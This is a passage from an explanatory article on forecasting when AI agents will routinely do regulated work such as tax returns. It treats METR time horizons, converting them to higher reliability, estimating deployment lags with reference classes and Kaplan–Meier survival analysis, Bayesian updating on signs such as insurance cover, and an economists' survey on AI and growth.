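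| Access through a professional | Weakens for advice only | Anyone can ask a chatbot, but prescriptions and operations still need a licence holder |
| Actions outside the assigned task | New | Agents can act on other systems, while older tools only gave an output |
| Rapid replacement of models | New | Evidence about one version may not apply to the next |
| Faults shared by many users | New | One error in a common model can cause thousands of losses at once |

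## How should a forecast for agents in regulated work be built?

A forecast of when agents will do a regulated job combines estimates of the date when they can do the work reliably enough and the lag before they are actually used. Test results are good evidence for the date but poor evidence for the lag, so it helps to estimate the two separately.

A forecast might ask whether, by the end of 2032, American tax firms will routinely let agents prepare small businesses' tax returns without an accountant checking each one. Suppose a return takes a person four hours and firms would insist that 99% of returns are correct. If an accountant checked every return and caught nine in ten of the agent's errors, the agent would only have to get 90% of returns right for 99% of the returns clients received to be correct. The forecast therefore needs a separate, earlier capability date for supervised use,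 though people often miss errors when they trust the software.

### Measuring capability by the length of a task

The best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest is to pick out a type of file from a list of four, which takes a person three seconds, and one of the longer ones is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies, which takes eight hours.

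The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and averaged the times of the successful attempts. They then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to the results. The curve gives the chance of success as 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon (the human time at which its chance of success is 50%), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

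In the 2025 paper, horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, doubling every 207 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used 228 tasks, found that horizons doubled faster among newer models, every 131 days for those released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
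| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first two rows come from METR's revised estimates and the third from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The intervals widened because METR had few tasks hard enough for the newest models and had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned from May 2026 that readings above 16 hours were unreliable.

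*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November 2026 update, which added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to press coverage summarised in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had extended the trend to predict a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. A working week is at the top of that range, so this was another capability forecast that was too low.

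The pace of growth is more certain than the length of any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human timings. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but a consistent error in the timings could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. At the latest pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months, so even an error of that size barely changes a forecast several years ahead.

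### What 99% reliability costs

Few clients would accept a tax return with a 50% chance of being right. The simplest way to convert a 50% horizon into a stricter one is to assume a constant failure rate, meaning the agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of the task. The chance of completing a task of length t is then 0.5^(t/h), where h is the 50% horizon, and the longest task the agent can complete with reliability r is h × log₂(1/r). For a model with a 50% horizon of 24 hours, the formula gives these limits.

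| Reliability required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24 hours |
| 80% | 7 hours 44 minutes |
| 90% | 3 hours 39 minutes |
| 99% | 21 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2 minutes |

A constant failure rate implies that the 80% horizon should be 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found it was four to six times shorter, so the assumption already overestimates the 80% horizon. GPT-5, a typical case, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. A constant failure rate would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but the measured one was 25 minutes.

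The formula fails because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with that pattern can't reach 99% success just by taking on somewhat shorter tasks, because it will always fail some of those too.

METR's curve allows for this variation. If β is set so that the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, a model with a 50% horizon of 24 hours would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 4 to 15 minutes. This range is a guess, because METR publishes no 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

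Splitting a job into short pieces may also help less than either formula suggests. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, though difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Cutting a half-hour task into five-minute steps might therefore improve reliability very little.

These formulas can give a rough capability date for the four-hour tax return. The table starts from a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and assumes that horizons keep doubling at either the latest reported pace or the slower pace in the 2025 paper.

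| Assumption about reliability | 50% horizon needed | Date if doubling takes 3.6 months | Date if doubling takes 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 276 hours | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| METR's curve, with an 80% horizon five times shorter | 830 hours | March 2028 | May 2029 |

### From software tests to the job itself

The dates in that table could easily be too early, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score most of them. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback. In the November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

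Agents also perform worse inside AI companies than METR's horizons suggest. OpenAI reported that its agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, which implies a 50% horizon of roughly three hours rather than a working week. Success varied widely by type of work. Agents completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the tasks in one category of complex coding (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

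Naam (2026) estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal ones at 80% reliability, and 41 times longer than Google's. These ratios are Naam's reconstruction, and they compare different kinds of measurement. Real work includes some tasks that nobody could complete as described, which sharply lowers an 80% horizon. But even a gap a third as large would add about a year to a forecast at the latest pace, or two years at the older one.

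A forecast based on METR's curve should also use the time each task takes someone new to the particular client or codebase. On a sample of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times better. A tax return that takes a client's regular accountant an hour, for example, might take an accountant new to that client all day.

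For these reasons, forecasters should use results from a trial on the actual job instead of the horizon as soon as they are available. Renewing a prescription takes a doctor a few minutes, and a 24-hour horizon implies a success rate of more than 99.8% on a three-minute task. In Utah's pilot, two reviewing doctors between them accepted 97% of the renewals that the AI recommended. Some of the other 3% may not have been mistakes, but a forecast based on software tests would still have overestimated the AI's accuracy.

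### Adding the lag

The second part of the forecast is a set of possible lags between reliability and routine unsupervised use, each with a probability. In this example, agents are equally likely to become reliable enough to prepare the tax returns in 2027 or 2029. The lag has a 30% chance of being two years, a 40% chance of being five years and a 30% chance of being ten years. Adding each lag to each year gives six possible dates for routine unsupervised use, and multiplying the chances gives the probability of each date.

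| Lag | Capability in 2027 | Capability in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2029 (15%) | 2031 (15%) |
| 5 years | 2032 (20%) | 2034 (20%) |
| 10 years | 2037 (15%) | 2039 (15%) |

Three of the six dates fall by the end of 2032, and their chances add up to 50%. That total would rise to 70% if capability were certain to arrive in 2027, or to 65% if capability stayed uncertain but the ten-year lag shrank to five years.

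In this example, better news about capability therefore raises the forecast slightly more than a shorter lag does, but only because of the deadline. For use by the end of 2034, the original forecast is 70%. It would stay at 70% if capability were certain to arrive in 2027, but would rise to 100% if the longest lag were cut to five years. Someone who follows AI benchmarks closely could keep improving the capability part of the forecast without learning anything about the outcome in 2034.

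Together, the two changes would raise the 2032 figure from 50% to 100%, more than the sum of their separate effects, because an early capability date makes little difference when the lag is ten years.

A real forecast should allow for capability arriving after 2029, and for the possibility that the law reserves the work for people indefinitely. A 10% chance of such a law would cut the 2032 figure from 50% to 45%. The example also assumes that the lag doesn't depend on when capability arrives. If capability arrived two years later, regulators and insurers could use the extra time to prepare, which might shorten the lag.

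The lag must also start from the milestone that the capability forecast predicts. Most published lags start from a first demonstration, so they include the years developers spent making the system reliable. That work took up most of the five years between the first solo ride in a driverless car and a public taxi service. Adding those five years to a date when agents will already be 99% reliable would count the same work twice.

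### Choosing cases to compare

Forecasters usually estimate a lag by looking at similar technologies, which they call a reference class. The best matches face the same obstacles as the system being forecast, even if they come from a different field. AI note-taking is a reasonable guide to agents that draft documents for a professional to sign, because neither needs a regulator's approval or a new fee. The eye test for diabetes is a better guide to agents that act alone. Driverless taxis are a good guide to how hard it is to prove that serious errors are rare, but a poor guide to cost, because an agent needs no vehicles.

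The probabilities in the tax example could be based on such cases. Two years is about how long note-taking software took to reach most large American health systems. Five years is how long the eye test took to get from its trial to a national Medicare payment rate. Ten years allows for a tool that remains uncommon even after insurers pay for it. The last case may deserve less weight for tax returns, because the firm that pays for the agent also keeps the savings.

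A common mistake is to estimate the lag between trial and routine use only from tools that have reached routine use. In a hypothetical example, ten tools each passed a convincing trial in the past eight years. Four reached routine use, after two, two, four and six years. The other six have not, and their trials were one, three, five, seven, eight and eight years ago. The four that reached routine use took 3.5 years on average, and three of them took less than five years, so a forecast based on those four alone would give a 75% chance of routine use within five years.

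That estimate leaves out the slow tools because they are slow. A better method, called Kaplan–Meier, uses the data on each tool for as long as it has been observed.

| Years after trial | Tools observed that long and still waiting | Reached routine use that year | Estimated share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 7/9 = 78% |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 78% × 5/6 = 65% |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 65% × 3/4 = 49% |

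By this method, the chance of routine use within five years is 35%, less than half the first estimate, and the median lag is six years. The method assumes that recent tools will spread at the same pace as older ones, which may be wrong if agents are easier to install. Products that their makers have abandoned should count as never reaching routine use, because treating them as still waiting implies that they might yet succeed.

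The list of cases should also include every tool that looked promising at the time of its trial, even those that people have since forgotten.

### Signs that should move the forecast

A forecaster should write down in advance which events would change the estimate and by how much. Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing events that anyone can observe, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself or automating more than half of AI research. Those two events would move the estimated capability date earlier, while other events would change the estimated deployment lag.

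| Strong sign of a shorter lag | Obstacle it removes | Weaker event that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| Several insurers cover work that no professional has checked | Liability | A developer buys a policy for its own pilot |
| Medicare sets a permanent billing code and a fee that covers a typical clinic's costs | Payment | A temporary code, or a fee too low for most clinics |
| A regulator lets agents act alone as a normal, renewable permission | Approval | A "breakthrough" designation, or a waiver for a few hundred patients |
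| Firms with no connection to the developer stop checking every output | Organisation | A company announces that it is building agents |

For tax returns, the clearest sign would be a change in the rule that a paid preparer must sign each one.

Bayes' rule gives how far a sign should move the forecast. Suppose the forecaster will look in mid-2027 for insurers that cover unchecked returns, and puts the chance of finding them at 60% if the lag is two years, 30% if it is five and 10% if it is ten. If the forecaster finds them, they multiply each of these percentages by the original chance of that lag, then scale the results to add up to 100% to get the new chance of each lag.

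| | Original forecast | If insurers offer cover | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-year lag | 30% | 55% | 18% |
| 5-year lag | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| 10-year lag | 30% | 9% | 40% |
| Routine use by the end of 2032 | 50% | 73% | 39% |

Finding no insurance cover should lower the forecast by 11 points. Forecasters easily forget this half of the calculation because nobody reports that an insurer has again declined to write a policy. They can avoid this by setting a date to check for cover and lowering the forecast if they find none.

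Falling employment can be a misleading sign of AI adoption. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) cites research that found a 13% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. But a Danish study found similar falls that had no strong link to whether firms had adopted generative AI. Something else may have caused at least part of the decline.

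### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues also ran the survey that comes closest to separating AI capability from its consequences. They asked economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public for ordinary forecasts about the American economy, and then for new ones assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people. The researchers told participants that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely it was used, and that regulation or practical difficulties might delay its use. The scenario therefore sets a date for when AI has these abilities and leaves participants to estimate how much later people will use them.

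| | Ordinary forecast | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 2.5% | About 4% |
| Share of adults in the labour force in 2050 | Small decline from 62% | 55% |

The first column gives the median in every group, and the second gives the experts' forecasts. Government and private forecasters typically expect growth of about 2%, so participants already expected AI or something else to raise growth slightly. On average, economists put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61%. Forecast growth is about 1.5 percentage points higher under the rapid scenario. If that lasted twenty years, the economy would be about a third larger than it would be with 2.5% growth.

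These effects are large, but they are small for a world in which machines can do most office work by 2030 as cheaply as people. The experts attribute about half of the fall in the labour force to AI, or roughly 10 million jobs, spread over the twenty years after the capability arrives. If they expected employers to replace people within two or three years and those people to stay out of work, their forecasts should show much larger and earlier losses.

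The answers are consistent with a long lag, and participants gave slow adoption as one reason for expecting growth to stay near its historical trend. But nobody can calculate the lag from these answers, because other things could also explain them. Firms might adopt AI quickly while the people they replace find other jobs, leaving the labour force almost unchanged, and shortages of power or equipment might slow growth. The figures also cover the whole economy, where most work needs no licence, so the lag in regulated work could be longer than any average the experts had in mind.

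Economic models differ for similar reasons. Karger and colleagues cite one estimate that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points to annual productivity growth, and another of 0.5 to 1.3 points that depends partly on how many firms adopt AI.

The survey also found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they expect very capable AI to have different effects, and much less because they expect it to arrive at different times. Similarly, the capability dates in the tax example are only two years apart while the lags are up to eight years apart, so the lag accounts for 91% of the variance in the date of routine use. Disagreement between experts differs from uncertainty within one forecast, but a more precise capability date would remove only a small part of either.
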